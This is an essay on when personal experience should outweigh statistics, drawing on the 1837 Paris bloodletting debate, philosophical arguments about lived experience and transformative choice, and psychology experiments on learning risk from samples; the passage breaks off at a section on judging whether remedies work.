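# Lived Experience and Statistical Evidence: When Intuition Should Override Data, and How to Tell Sound Intuitions from Mistaken Ones

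## What the dispute is about

Lived experience is what a person knows from having gone through something, rather than from reading or hearing about it. Statistical evidence consists of systematic observations of many cases, summarised as rates, averages or predictions. The two often support different conclusions, and doctors, philosophers, psychologists and statisticians have long argued about when each should override the other.

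Suppose a resident of a large city changes trains at the same station every day. Twice in one month, she sees a man steal a phone from someone's bag in full view of the platform and walk away. She tells a friend that crime is getting out of control, and the friend answers that crime in the city is at a record low.

The friend has a good case. Each entry in the crime figures represents somebody who lost a phone or a wallet, and the two thefts the resident saw belong in that total along with thousands like them. The rate also takes in the far more numerous people who got home without incident and have no story to tell. She has no comparable record of the station ten years ago, only a sense that this sort of thing used to be rarer. If she goes by her month on one platform, she keeps two observations and throws out all the others.

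She also has a good case, and she can make it without disputing the friend's arithmetic. The total includes only recorded thefts. If most people who lose phones at that station never report it, the two thefts she knows of are missing from the figures, along with others like them. Even a complete count would cover only what its compilers chose to measure. Theft can fall across a city while rising at one station, or fall while the remaining thieves become more brazen, which may be what bothers her.

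The dispute arises partly because "crime is getting out of control" combines three claims: that a man took a phone on Tuesday, that theft is common at this station, and that theft is rising across the city. A record low for the city is almost no evidence against the claim about Tuesday, weak evidence against the claim about the station and, if the count is accurate, strong evidence against the claim about the city. The resident and her friend can therefore argue for years even if each is right about the claim they have in mind.

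### The terms

German has two words for "experience". *Erfahrung* is knowledge built up through practice and repetition, and *Erlebnis* is an event that makes an impression on the person who lives through it. The German philosopher Wilhelm Dilthey based the human sciences on *Erlebnis* and held that this distinguished them from the natural sciences, which rest on *Erfahrung*. "Lived experience" translates *Erlebnis*, and social researchers now use the phrase for what people know about something, such as an illness or poverty, from having lived through it.

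"Trust experience" can be two separate pieces of advice, because "experience" can mean *Erfahrung*, knowledge built up over many cases, or *Erlebnis*, living through something oneself. A nurse with thirty years on a cardiac ward has *Erfahrung* of heart attacks, having seen how hundreds of cases turned out. Her patient has the *Erlebnis* of only one, but knows what it was like, which the nurse may not. The word was ambiguous long before people spoke of "lived experience". The medical historian Tröhler (2020), in *Probabilistic thinking and the evaluation of therapies, 1700-1900*, finds that French medical writers around 1800 agreed that good treatment rested on "experience", but used the word for personal opinions, single case histories and hospital data alike.

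An anecdote is a report of one or a few cases that nobody collected systematically. An experience becomes an anecdote when someone offers it as evidence for a wider claim. Jacques Rousseau, who teaches critical thinking and ethics at the University of Cape Town, argues in Synapses' *Anecdotes versus data in public discourse* that the sceptic's slogan "the plural of anecdote is not data" is sound but often irrelevant. Dismissing a story as "just" an anecdote makes sense when the question is how common a kind of event is or what causes it, because one story can seldom settle either, but not when the question is what the event meant to a person.

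Intuition is a judgement that comes to mind without awareness of the cues that produced it. Psychologists explain much of it as recognition, in which the mind matches a new situation to stored ones. People often confuse intuition with experience, which is what happened to someone. Suppose a manager hires three graduates of the same college and all three quit within a year. The manager's experience is accurate, but the intuition it leaves, that graduates of that college do not stay, may be wrong, since perhaps most people in that job quit within a year wherever they studied. Someone can therefore accept the manager's experience and still doubt the intuition.

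A base rate is how common something is in a population before anyone knows anything about the particular case. The reference class is the group whose rate someone uses to judge that case. Suppose thieves strike on one journey in 50,000 across the city, but on one in 4,000 among journeys through the resident's station after ten at night. Both base rates can be correct, but they belong to different reference classes, and the second is the better guide for someone standing on that platform at eleven at night. Many disputes that look like experience against statistics are about which group a case belongs to.

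### Bloodletting and the debate of 1837

Arguments of this kind are at least as old as the attempt to apply probability to medicine. In 1760 the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli calculated that inoculating everyone with smallpox, a procedure that killed about one person in 200, would add about three years to average life expectancy, then under 27. Jean d'Alembert, another mathematician, replied that a couple of extra years on average, at some unknown later date, would not tempt an individual to risk dying now. Bernoulli thought this ridiculous, because he believed a rational person would choose what the calculation favoured. According to Tröhler, the dispute already raised the question of whether a result from a group applies to any one member of it, which doctors fought over in the next century.

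That later fight began with the use of leeches to treat fever. The Paris doctor François Broussais taught that all fevers came from inflamed organs, and his followers set leeches on the skin over the organ they suspected. In 1833 alone, France imported 42 million leeches. Pierre Louis, a hospital physician with a huge collection of his own case records, doubted the theory and decided to count how patients fared. His "numerical method" used no mathematics beyond proportions. It meant sorting patients into groups that were alike except for their treatment, then comparing how many in each group recovered and how fast.

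*The bloodletting controversy* (Morabia 2004, James Lind Library) describes Louis's study of 77 patients who had the same well-defined form of pneumonia and had been healthy before they fell ill. Doctors had bled all of them, so Louis could not compare bleeding with no bleeding. Instead, he compared 41 patients first bled within four days of onset with 36 first bled between the fifth and ninth days. The early group was ill for about three days less on average, but 44 per cent of them died, against 25 per cent of the late group. Louis himself called this result "startling and apparently absurd".

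Patients who reached the fifth day might already have survived the worst, which would make late bleeding look more effective than it was, so he compared the severity of symptoms in the two groups and found no difference. He also noticed that there were nearly twice as many patients over fifty among those bled on the first day as among those bled later, and he thought this must have contributed heavily to the deaths. He is remembered for discrediting bloodletting, but he concluded that it had some use, within narrow limits, and that doctors should reserve it for severe inflammations of important organs, preferably using a lancet rather than leeches.

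James Jackson, a physician at the Massachusetts General Hospital, had a small comparison group of the kind Louis lacked. Of the 34 pneumonia cases he reviewed in his hospital's register, five had not been bled, except that one of them was given six leeches. Those five began to recover after 14.6 days on average, against about 13 for the 29 whom doctors had bled. The day of admission made a bigger difference than the bleeding. Patients admitted in the first four days of their illness recovered in about eleven and a half days, and those admitted on the fifth or sixth took nearly fifteen. A British reviewer, in an April 1837 article titled *Researches on the Effects of Bloodletting in Some Inflammatory Diseases*, concluded that bleeding did shorten pneumonia, but by much less than doctors believed. The comparison group was very small, and the reviewer noted that the illness of those five patients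 was milder to begin with.

In the same month, the Academy of Medicine in Paris opened a debate on whether statistics belonged in medicine. According to Murphy (1981), in *Medical Knowledge and Statistical Methods in Early Nineteenth-Century France*, the immediate cause was a report on typhoid from a commission that included Louis. The report concerned a study that claimed better results for repeated purging than for bleeding. Some members objected to this kind of evidence, and the debate ran from April to July.

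Benigno Risueño d'Amador, a physician trained at Montpellier, led the attack with a text he read on 25 April, published as *Mémoire sur le calcul des probabilités appliqué à la médecine*. His central complaint was moral. He said that the numerist tries to heal as many patients as possible out of a given number, rather than the patient in front of him, and that this aim is "essentially anti-medical". He asked what would happen to the minority if doctors followed the treatment that suits the majority. Tröhler (2020), in *The French road to Gavarret's clinical application of probabilistic thinking Part 2*, adds that d'Amador demanded certainty and warned that medicine would become a lottery if doctors settled for probabilities. He wanted doctors to reason from the similarity between cases instead of counting them, and to leave the last step, from general knowledge to the individual patient's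 treatment, to the instinct of a gifted and well-trained physician.

Louis had already published an answer to the objection about individual differences, and it is the best argument on his side. Patients do differ, and nobody can measure every difference, but this is a problem for every method of judging a treatment. An experienced doctor relying on memory is also comparing patients who were not alike. Louis wrote that it was "precisely on this account that enumeration becomes necessary", because in large groups the differences tend to cancel out. Morabia points out that he was too confident. Differences between patients can be relied on to balance only if chance decides who gets which treatment, and chance had not decided when Louis's patients were bled. His own remark about the over-fifties shows how the differences can fail to balance.

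D'Amador was right that an average doesn't show which patients will do badly. The physiologist Claude Bernard later made the same point more sharply, arguing that knowing an operation kills two patients in five gives a surgeon no certainty about the next one. Even without that certainty, the death rates help a patient choose between that operation and another that kills one in five. The mathematician Siméon Denis Poisson made a similar argument in the book he published shortly after the debate. He held that if a remedy has worked in a very large number of similar cases and seldom failed, it will very probably work in the next.

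The weak spot in Poisson's sentence is the word "similar", and d'Amador had a valid point here. If a doctor can see a feature that places this patient in the minority, the average for all patients is the wrong number to use, and the average for a narrower reference class would be better. But the doctor has to be able to tell in advance which patients are the exceptions, and the only way to find out whether he can is to record the exceptions he makes and how they turn out. D'Amador rejected such records on principle, because he thought a doctor could never judge the usefulness of his art by large numbers. Yet he used large numbers himself to cast doubt on smallpox vaccination, arguing that it had not lowered the national death rate.

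The debate ended in bickering, but both sides agreed that statistics could guide public health. Even Louis Castel, an opponent of the numerical method, accepted statistics on climate, season, age and occupation for this purpose, though he rejected their use in treatment. Murphy describes this as the profession's general attitude. Castel's stated reason was that Pierre Louis's cases were too mixed to compare. That charge was unfair, at least to the pneumonia study. When Morabia and a colleague showed one of Louis's case descriptions to 43 present-day chest physicians, all of them agreed with his diagnosis.

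The better objection, that Louis's groups were too small, came from a supporter of statistics in medicine. Jules Gavarret, a physician who had studied under Poisson, argued in an 1840 textbook that a difference between two treatments should be disregarded unless it exceeds a limit that depends on the number of patients observed. He wanted about 300 patients in each group, or at least 200, and a 99.5 per cent probability that chance had not produced the difference. Louis had groups of 41 and 36, and their death rates differed by 19 percentage points. Groups that small would need a gap of roughly 30 points to meet Gavarret's standard, while groups of 300 would need 11. Morabia's re-analysis gives a p-value of 0.07, which means that if timing made no difference to survival, chance alone would produce a gap at least this big about 7 per cent of the time. Louis's result is therefore decent evidence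 against the idea that early bleeding saved lives, but only weak evidence that it killed patients.

Many working doctors saw no need to count cases. The question the British reviewer of 1837 heard most often was "To what purpose this counting?", since doctors thought a man could do no better than publish all his cases. The reviewer replied that hardly anyone reads cases, and that nobody who does will take the trouble to work out what they add up to. An earlier British review of Louis, *An Essay on Clinical Instruction* (1836), granted that a doctor hurrying between patients probably does learn from them every day, but said that only figures could convey that learning to anyone else.

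The busy doctor is therefore in much the same position as the resident at the station. Both may well know something that they cannot show to a person who was not there. A single experience and a count are good for different things, so to settle their cases we have to ask what each can establish and how far each should move a person's beliefs when the two conflict. D'Amador's remark about vaccination raises the hardest question, which is what rule would pick out the intuitions worth trusting before anyone knows how things turned out. Nearly everyone trusts experience on some matters and figures on others, usually without saying why.

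## What one person's experience can establish

When the resident at the station says that crime is getting out of control, she mixes a claim about an event with claims about rates. People also use their experience to make claims about what something is like, what causes it and what to do about it. One honest report supports these five kinds of claim to very different degrees, and the differences are easiest to see by following a single story through all five.

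A police officer pulls a driver over for speeding, shouts at him and writes him a ticket. The driver, who belongs to an ethnic minority, had expected a warning. That evening he tells his friends that the town's police pick on people like him.

If a driver says that a police officer shouted at him during a traffic stop, and he is honest and remembers the stop correctly, then the officer did shout at him. That one case disproves the claim that officers in the town never shout at drivers. If the police department receives only three complaints a year, that is a reason to check a stranger's story before accepting it.

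The driver also knows what the stop was like for him. Perhaps he was frightened when the officer came to the window, or humiliated because his daughter was in the car. Nobody can get that from the department's records, and nobody else is in a good position to correct him. But he is an authority only on his own stop, and another driver might have found the same shouting merely tiresome.

A man who has seen officers shout at someone during one traffic stop can show that such stops happen, but not how common they are. To estimate a rate, he would need to know how many drivers the officers stopped and how many of those they shouted at. He will probably still come away with a strong impression of the rate because of the way memory works.

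His experience doesn't establish why he got the ticket either. Timothy Hsiao, in *The Lived Experience Fallacy*, discusses almost the same case and lists other explanations: the officer may ticket everyone above a certain speed, may have flipped a coin, or may have been having a bad day. Race may well have been the reason, but the driver can't find that out from the stop alone. Someone would have to compare him with drivers of other races whom the same officer caught at the same speed. If the officer had used a racial insult, the driver would have observed some evidence of the motive himself.

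Now suppose he wants the town's officers to wear cameras. He can't tell from his own stop whether cameras would end the shouting, because that depends on how officers behave when they wear them, and the one officer he met had no camera. He does know what would have made the stop bearable for him, which is useful to a town that wants better stops.

### Hsiao's argument

Hsiao, a philosopher who teaches logic and critical thinking, holds that appeals to lived experience are just bad statistical reasoning. He gives the example of a man who hears that smoking causes cancer and replies that his grandfather smoked all his life and never got it. Hardly anyone finds this convincing. Yet when Hsiao's students hear that marijuana raises the risk of some mental illnesses, or that children of single mothers do worse on average, some of them answer that they turned out fine. In his view, a person who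 cites an experience of racism to show that racism is widespread makes the same mistake as the smoker's grandson.

The argument has two premises:

1. A single case can neither confirm nor refute a claim about a rate.
2. People who appeal to lived experience are offering single cases for or against a claim about a rate.

If both are true, these appeals prove nothing.

The premise about single cases is right if "confirm" and "refute" mean "prove" and "disprove", except that one case can disprove a claim that the rate is zero or 100 per cent. But Hsiao also calls his students' experiences "irrelevant", which is slightly too strong. Suppose 1 per cent of people develop a certain mental illness, and the dispute is whether marijuana raises this to 2 per cent. A user has a 99 per cent chance of staying well if marijuana is harmless and a 98 per cent chance if it isn't. His good health is therefore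 evidence that marijuana is harmless, but such weak evidence that ignoring it makes no practical difference.

A report of the rarer outcome is stronger evidence about how often each outcome occurs, so it outweighs a report of the more common one. Hsiao imagines two men, John, whom the police mistreated, and Bob, whom they treated well, and says that their experiences seem to cancel each other out. Suppose two people disagree about whether officers mistreat one driver in a hundred or ten in a hundred, and they ask two drivers chosen at random, who turn out to be John and Bob. John's answer is ten times as likely at the higher rate, while Bob's is only slightly more likely at the lower rate (99 per cent against 90). Together, the two answers are about nine times as likely if the higher rate is correct.

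That calculation assumes the case was picked at random. But people usually hear about John because he has a grievance, while Bob has no reason to mention an uneventful stop. In a town where officers stop thousands of drivers a year, someone will have a story like John's at either rate, so hearing it hardly helps show which rate is right. Hsiao's conclusion is therefore nearly right for most of the stories we hear, but the problem is how they reach us, not that they are single cases.

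### What people use their experience to claim

People who appeal to experience may not always be arguing about how common something is, though some clearly are. Hsiao opens *Lived Experiences Aren't Special*, an earlier version of the essay published in Quillette, with a discussion in which he cited data that seemed to count against the view that racism is widespread. Another participant replied that he didn't care about the data, because his own experiences as a person of colour trumped it. If the participant meant that his experiences showed how widespread racism is, Hsiao's objection is a good one.

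The law professor Ilya Somin agrees with most of this but allows two exceptions, in Reason's *Pitfalls of Relying on "Lived Experience" to Resolve Debates over Public Policy*. The first is that one credible witness is enough to refute a claim that something never happens. Somin's example is the Chinese government's denial that it runs concentration camps for Uighurs, which former inmates have contradicted. With a single witness, though, people often end up arguing about whether to believe them. The second is that often only people who have gone through something can fully grasp how it felt. Somin adds that such feelings are rarely enough to base a policy on, and that someone who has never been in a camp can still understand why the camps are a grave injustice.

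Hsiao concedes nearly as much. He distinguishes knowing that something is the case from knowing it by experience, and says he knows drunk driving is bad without having been a victim of it. He also allows that mistreatment by the police may give a person unique insight into what oppression is like. So by his own account, his second premise is false of many appeals to experience. If a politician says that no child in the country goes to school hungry and a woman answers that she did, she is not making a statistical claim. Neither is a patient who tells a surgeon that the recovery was much more frightening than the leaflet suggested. Hsiao could reply that he was only attacking people who infer that an injustice is widespread, and his argument does work against them. But the same sentence can be either kind of claim. "The police here treat people like me badly" might mean that they have treated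 the speaker badly or that they usually treat such people badly, and a listener should find out which before applying Hsiao's objection.

Hsiao anticipates the reply that many similar experiences add up to good evidence. He answers that anyone who combines them has picked the ones that fit and left out the rest, like a person who thinks a candidate can't have won because everyone they know voted against him. This is a fair criticism of a campaign that publishes a hundred stories from people who wrote in to complain. It doesn't apply to a researcher who picks 2,000 drivers at random and asks each what happened the last time an officer stopped them, because drivers then have the same chance of being in the sample whatever their experience was. The evidence that smoking causes cancer also comes from many individual smokers, including some who lived to old age. Pierre Louis's tables of pneumonia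 patients combined individual cases too, and they were informative because he didn't choose patients by whether they had recovered.

Hsiao also says that lived experiences can't establish how common institutional injustice is, because institutions extend far beyond what any individual can perceive. He is right about one person's experience. But if those 2,000 drivers also report their race, their speed and whether they got a ticket, a researcher can check whether officers ticket minority drivers more often than others at the same speed, which no driver could have observed alone.

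His last argument is against the idea that the experiences of oppressed people deserve special weight. If they have this weight on their own merits, relying on them is the statistical fallacy again. If they have it only because of a theory of oppression, using them to support that theory is circular. The circularity objection looks sound. The fallacy objection only works if the experiences are used to support claims about rates, so it doesn't affect the driver's authority on what it was like to be in that car.

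### Whether victims know what to do

Somin argues that people who have suffered some evil often have no special insight into how to prevent it. Survivors of school shootings, for instance, don't necessarily know what would stop the next one. Some favour more gun control and others favour stronger gun rights, so a politician on either side can find a survivor who agrees. He makes the same point with Barack Obama and the Supreme Court justice Clarence Thomas, two black men who grew up in largely fatherless homes, experienced racism and wrote memoirs about it, but drew very different political conclusions. Somin thinks the majority opinion of a group doesn't settle the matter either, because ignorance and partisanship influence majority opinion in every group.

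People who have lived through the same thing disagree about how to remedy it, which suggests that experience alone is not enough to show someone the remedy. Hsiao compares them to somebody who loses everything in an economic depression and learns what it is like to fall into poverty, but learns nothing about economic policy.

Both arguments leave room for smaller insights. Suppose the driver tries to complain and discovers that the form requires the officer's badge number, which the officer had refused to give him. He has found a fault in the procedure that its designers may not know about. He still knows only that the problem occurs, but he needs no theory of policing to see the fairly obvious repair. He would need much more than his own experience to work out whether an easier form would make officers behave better.

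Somin has personal experience of poverty, anti-Semitism, immigration and online death threats. He says that when he told part of his own story in a book on immigration, he tried to emphasise only the parts that systematic data had shown to be typical. He used the story to illustrate what the data had already established.

### Learning from others what it will be like

Somin's exception for how something felt concerns the person who went through it. It is harder to say how much anyone else can learn from that person's report, especially someone deciding whether to go through the same thing.

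The philosopher L. A. Paul thinks that in some important cases people can learn less than they need from others' experience. In *Becoming a Vampire*, Paul (2014) asks you to imagine having a single chance to become a vampire. All your friends have already done it and love it, but they say you can't understand what it's like until you are one. Paul calls an experience "epistemically transformative" if it teaches you something you could not have learned any other way. Her everyday example is tasting durian, a fruit that some people find delicious and others revolting, because nobody can know its taste without trying it. She calls an experience "personally transformative" if it changes what you care about, and she thinks having a first child is transformative in both ways.

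Paul's argument concerns people who choose by thinking about what their future would be like for them. To choose rationally in this way, you have to put a value on each possible future, weight it by its probability and take the option with the highest total. You can't know what a transformative experience is like before you have it, so Paul argues that you can't put a value on it and therefore can't choose rationally on this basis. In *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* (2015), she concludes that neither having a child nor remaining childless is a rational choice if it rests on what you imagine having a child would be like for you.

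Paul thinks other people's reports have some value but are incomplete, and that it is suspect to rely on them alone. The vampires who recommend the change now have the preferences of vampires, while you are choosing as a human. She also finds it unsatisfying to make a decision about one's own life by ignoring one's own perspective and going by how people in general respond. She proposes that people choose according to whether they want to discover who they will become.

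An experiment by the Harvard psychologist Daniel Gilbert and three colleagues seems to point the other way (*The surprising power of neighborly advice*, Science, 2009). Thirty-three female students each had a five-minute "speed date" with one of eight male students. Beforehand, each woman predicted how much she would enjoy the date, on a scale from 1 to 100. Some women based the prediction on the man's photograph and a short profile, with details such as his age, home town and favourite film. Others saw only the rating that another woman had given her own date with the same man.

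The women who had only the stranger's rating predicted their enjoyment with 49 per cent less error, meaning a smaller gap between predicted and actual enjoyment, according to Time's *Your neighbor probably knows better than you do what you will like* (2009). Still, National Geographic's *To predict what will make you happy, ask a stranger* reports that 75 per cent of the women thought the profile would have given them a better forecast of the date they had just had, and 84 per cent thought so about a future date with someone else.

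In a second experiment, 88 students wrote a story and were told that a peer would use it to sort them into one of three personality types. All were assigned the unflattering type C, whose members supposedly "sacrifice their beliefs because they seek contentment rather than challenge". Beforehand, half had predicted their reaction from full descriptions of the types. The other half had predicted theirs knowing only how one earlier student had felt on being classed as a C, and their predictions were off by 63 per cent less.

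These are large differences, but the first experiment was small. The published analysis includes 25 women, presumably because the other eight supplied the ratings. The design may also be flawed. After each woman made her prediction, the researchers showed her the information she had not yet seen, so that everyone went into the date knowing the same things. Every woman had therefore read the stranger's rating before giving her own. If that number pulled her rating towards it, predictions based on it would look more accurate than they were. A photograph and a few facts about favourite food also give little basis for imagining a date.

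In a passage reproduced in *The surprising power of neighborly advice* (Bownds, 2009), Gilbert and his colleagues write that asking someone else predicts a person's enjoyment better than imagination does when people differ little and imagine badly, and worse when the opposite is true. Suppose women's ratings of the same man have a standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, of 20 points. One woman's rating will then typically miss another woman's by about 28 points (20 × √2), because both ratings vary. The average of ten strangers' ratings will miss by about 21 (20 × √1.1), and no number of strangers will bring the typical miss below 20. So a woman who can usually guess her own enjoyment to within 15 points will do better to trust her imagination, and one who is usually off by 40 will do better to ask a stranger.

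Other people's ratings are a much worse guide to whether you will like durian. If half of all people rate it 80 and half rate it 20, a stranger's rating either matches yours or is off by 60. The average of a thousand ratings would be about 50, which is off by about 30 for everyone.

The difference between these cases accounts for most of the apparent conflict between Paul and Gilbert. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015) point out in *Expecting the Unexpected* that you can know how good or bad an experience would be for you without knowing what it is like. They have never undergone extreme torture and don't know what it is like, but they can be confident that they would hate it, partly because of what its victims report. They also imagine a "Mystery Closet" at a funfair. Nobody can know in advance what happens inside, but all of its thousands of customers have said they greatly valued it,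 so it is rational to go in. Similarly, a rating of 70 gave Gilbert's women no idea what the conversation would be like, but it was a decent forecast of whether they would enjoy it.

In correspondence that Dougherty and colleagues cite, Paul accepts that relying on testimony can be rational in the closet case, but replies that people's verdicts on many transformative experiences vary widely. Her point is very close to the condition that Gilbert's team set for their own method. Paul still disagrees with Dougherty and colleagues about whether this variation is a special problem. They think it is ordinary uncertainty, which decision theory is designed to handle. On their view, if half the people who try durian like it, you should put your chance of liking it at 50 per cent and decide whether to risk it.

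The philosopher Sarah Moss disputes that last step, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* illustrates her objection with childbirth. Suppose 50 per cent of people who give birth call the experience miraculous, but only 10 per cent of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who plans to decline one, or who can't yet rule out declining, would be wrong to put her chance at 50 per cent. With a new kind of experience, people often don't know which of their traits matter, so they can't tell which group's reports apply to them. This is the reference class problem again, and it remains even when the reports are honest and plentiful.

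People may also give too little weight to reports that do apply to them. In *My Imagination Versus Your Feelings*, Walsh and Ayton (2009) asked 591 people, nearly all students, to imagine a diagnosis and predict their happiness a year later on a scale from 1 to 9. Some read a description of kidney disease and dialysis. Others learned only that ten people who had lived with an unnamed condition for at least a year rated their happiness at 6.5 on average. A further group got both the description and the patients' average. People given only the description predicted the least happiness, and people given both predicted more. People given only the average predicted the most, but still clearly less than 6.5.

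None of the healthy respondents developed kidney disease, so Walsh and Ayton had to use the patients' average as their standard of accuracy. This assumes that the respondents would have ended up feeling much as the patients did, and there were only ten patients. But other research also finds that healthy people expect chronic illness to make them more miserable than it makes those who have it. One likely reason is that they fail to imagine getting used to it. Paul's worry about the vampires applies here in a milder form, because a patient who has adapted to dialysis may want somewhat different things than before. Someone who wants to know how happy they will be in a year can still use the patient's report, since they will probably adapt too. The change in what patients want matters more to someone asking whether they would be content to become a person who is happy with such a life.

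## How experience misjudges frequency and cause

A driver can't tell from one traffic stop how often the town's officers shout at people or why one of them ticketed him, but he will probably form an opinion on both. Such opinions tend to go wrong in a few predictable ways.

### Rare events and small samples

Suppose a cyclist has a 1 per cent chance of falling each time she crosses wet tram tracks. Her chance of staying upright is 0.99 on one crossing and 0.99 × 0.99 on two. In general, someone who runs a risk p on n separate occasions has a (1 − p)^n chance of never coming to harm. The cyclist's chance of making 100 crossings without a fall is therefore 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent.

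If cyclists have a 1% chance of falling each time they cross, and 100 cyclists each cross 100 times, about 37 will never fall, 37 will fall once and 26 will fall at least twice. Their combined experience, about 100 falls in 10,000 crossings, matches the true rate. But 37 of them have seen no sign of the danger, and 26 have reason to think it at least twice as great as it is.

The formula also shows that a cyclist with a 3 per cent risk of falling at each crossing would have only a 5 per cent chance of making 100 crossings without a fall. A clean record therefore makes a risk that high unlikely. It hardly helps her choose between a risk of one in 500 and one in 5,000, because she would probably have a clean record either way (an 82 per cent chance at the higher risk and 98 per cent at the lower). As a rule of thumb, n uneventful occasions rule out a risk much above 3/n but not a lower one.

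Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, tested how people use such samples by asking 100 students at the Technion in Haifa to choose between pairs of gambles for small sums of money. Half the students read a description of each gamble, such as a 10 per cent chance of 32 points and otherwise nothing. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons, and each click showed them one random outcome from that button's gamble. They could click as often as they liked, for free, before choosing which gamble to play for money.

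Each student faced three of the six problems below, so each percentage comes from 25 people. The better option is the one that pays more, or costs less, on average.

| Better option | Worse option | Chose the better option after reading | Chose the better option after sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of winning 4 | Win 3 for certain | 36% | 88% |
| 20% chance of winning 4 | 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 44% |
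| Lose 3 for certain | 10% chance of losing 32 | 64% | 28% |
| Lose 3 for certain | 80% chance of losing 4 | 28% | 56% |
| 10% chance of winning 32 | Win 3 for certain | 48% | 20% |
| 2.5% chance of winning 32 | 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 12% |

The students who had sampled chose as though the rarer outcome hardly mattered. This sometimes helped them. In the top row, the rare outcome is winning nothing, and they were much more willing than the readers to take that chance, which was the right decision. Over all six problems, though, they picked the better option 41 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent for the readers. The readers did poorly too. People who read about a rare outcome tend to give it more weight than its stated probability deserves, so a written statistic can also mislead.

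The students who sampled clicked a median of 15 times per problem, and 78 per cent of them saw the rare outcome less often than its probability would predict. In a problem with a 10 per cent chance of 32 points, 18 of the 25 students never saw the 32. Small samples underrepresent rare outcomes more often than they overrepresent them. If 1,000 people each draw 20 times from a gamble with a 10 per cent outcome, about 285 will see it exactly twice, the expected number, while about 323 will see it more often and 392 will see it once or never.

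The gap between the choices of people who read the odds and people who learn them by sampling is real but smaller than it first looked. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) pooled the choices of more than 6,000 people in similar experiments. The gap averaged 10 to 13 percentage points, depending on the measure, compared with 36 in the original study. It was about 20 points when one option was a sure thing and much smaller when both were gambles. People typically drew 20 times, and in 36 per cent of trials at least one possible outcome never came up.

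Small samples were the biggest cause of the difference but not the only one, since the difference persisted in trials where a person's sample happened to match the true odds. The 2004 team had also suggested that people give recent draws too much weight. Of 21 studies that tested this, ten found the effect, nine found no effect and two found the opposite.

Wulff and colleagues also found that when people had seen every possible outcome, they chose the option that had paid more in their own sample 66 per cent of the time. When they had missed one, they did so 89 per cent of the time. This is probably because small samples exaggerate differences. The two options differed in average payoff by about 40 per cent in people's samples, but by only 19 per cent in the gambles that others read about. Someone who has missed the rare outcome therefore doesn't feel short of information, because the choice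 looks easier than it is.

Hertwig and colleagues think this may explain some disagreements between doctors and parents over the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. Parents who looked up its side effects at the time read that about one child in 14,000 has a seizure. A doctor who has vaccinated 1,000 children has a 93 per cent chance of never having seen one. The same rate can therefore alarm a parent and leave a doctor calm. Neither reaction settles whether the vaccine is worth having, which depends on how the risk of a seizure compares with the risk from the diseases.

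### Acquaintances and memory

The buttons in these experiments gave random draws, but the people someone knows are not a random sample of any population. Max Roser, in Our World in Data's *The limits of our personal experience and the value of statistics* (2023), notes that the average American knows 611 people by name, and that even 800 acquaintances would be only 0.00001 per cent of the world's population.

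That percentage matters little in itself. If a researcher picked 800 people at random from the whole world, their answers would usually give the share who have electricity at home to within about 3.5 percentage points, and the size of the world's population would make almost no difference. A better reason to avoid generalizing from acquaintances, which Roser mentions only briefly, is that they are probably quite similar to the person who knows them. Someone in a rich city could ask all 800 of their acquaintances about electricity and conclude that everybody has it.

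Memory distorts the sample further, because vivid and extreme events are easier to recall. The resident who saw two thefts at her station remembers both but has forgotten nearly all the journeys on which nothing happened. She errs in the opposite direction from the students with the buttons, because people tend to give too much weight to a memorable event they have experienced and too little to a rare event they haven't. Even a perfect memory wouldn't entirely correct her judgment, since she is relying on a month that caught her attention because of the thefts.

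### Experience against the news

Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, accepts the usual complaints about first-hand experience. But in a 2021 Econlib post, he argues that hardly anyone who sets aside their own experience looks for a random sample. Instead, he says, they rely on the news, which has the same faults in a worse form. Journalists copy one another, so a hundred reports are not a hundred independent observations. They also look for shocking cases and have the money to find them. One of Caplan's readers adds that people with shocking stories seek out journalists, too.

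Caplan concludes that if the media warn you about something you haven't encountered in decades of life, you should trust your own experience. But if statisticians give the same warning, he thinks you should consider that you may have been lucky.

The essay *Littlewood's Law and the Global Media* uses arithmetic to show how news can make rare events seem common. In a world of eight billion people, something that happens to one person in a billion each month will happen about eight times a month, so news outlets could fill their pages with true stories about extremely unlikely events. Someone who hears ten stories of bad behaviour in a village of 100 learns something about the neighbours, but they would learn next to nothing about the people they are likely to meet from ten such stories drawn from the whole world.

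So Caplan has a strong case against the news, but a quiet life is good evidence only that the risk of crime isn't very high. If the risk of a serious assault is 1 per cent a year, a person has a 74 per cent chance of getting through 30 years without one. If the risk is half as great, the chance is 86 per cent. These chances are so close that nobody could tell from 30 quiet years whether serious assaults had doubled. At a risk of 10 per cent a year, however, only about 4 people in 100 would get through 30 years unharmed. Caplan's advice is therefore good for a viewer who has come to feel that an attack is just a matter of time, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether crime went up last year.

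Caplan also says that first-hand experience will almost certainly show you that racism is rare. A reader, James Richards, objected that Caplan doesn't belong to the group racism mainly targets, and cited a report that three quarters of white Americans have no non-white friends.

This objection is correct because the p in (1 − p)^n is the risk to the person whose record it is. A white man's risk of hearing a racist insult may be close to zero whether black people in his country hear one every week or never. His uneventful record is about equally likely in either case, so it is almost no evidence of how often they are insulted.

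He might still see or hear insults aimed at others. The economist Scott Sumner, replying to Caplan, said he had seen hundreds of examples of racism in the comments on his own blog, though few people had directed any at him. Another reader answered that online comments are a wildly unrepresentative sample of how people behave. That is fair, but a mostly white circle of friends is also unrepresentative. Caplan's rule works for dangers that threaten you about as much as they threaten other people. To judge other dangers, you would have to ask the people who face them.

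Another commenter on Caplan's post, Shane L, points out that people tend to think crime is rising nationally but isn't so bad where they live, because they judge the country by the news and their own area by experience. Gallup has asked Americans about both for decades and has usually found that more of them say crime is up nationally than locally.

Everyone lives somewhere, so if people judged both their own areas and the country correctly, their view of the country shouldn't be much gloomier than the average of their local views. At least one of the two judgements must be off. Shane L's explanation would fit Caplan's view, but people may also judge the place they chose to live too favourably. Finding out which judgement is closer to the truth would mean comparing both with a good count of crimes, which can be hard to get.

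### Why a remedy seems to work

Causes are harder to judge than frequencies. An effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the cause, and nobody experiences the latter. People usually compare what happened with how things were before instead. For example, a man takes a remedy for his cold on Tuesday, feels better on Friday and credits the remedy. He is comparing Friday with Tuesday, but he should compare how he felt on Friday with how he would have felt that day without the remedy.

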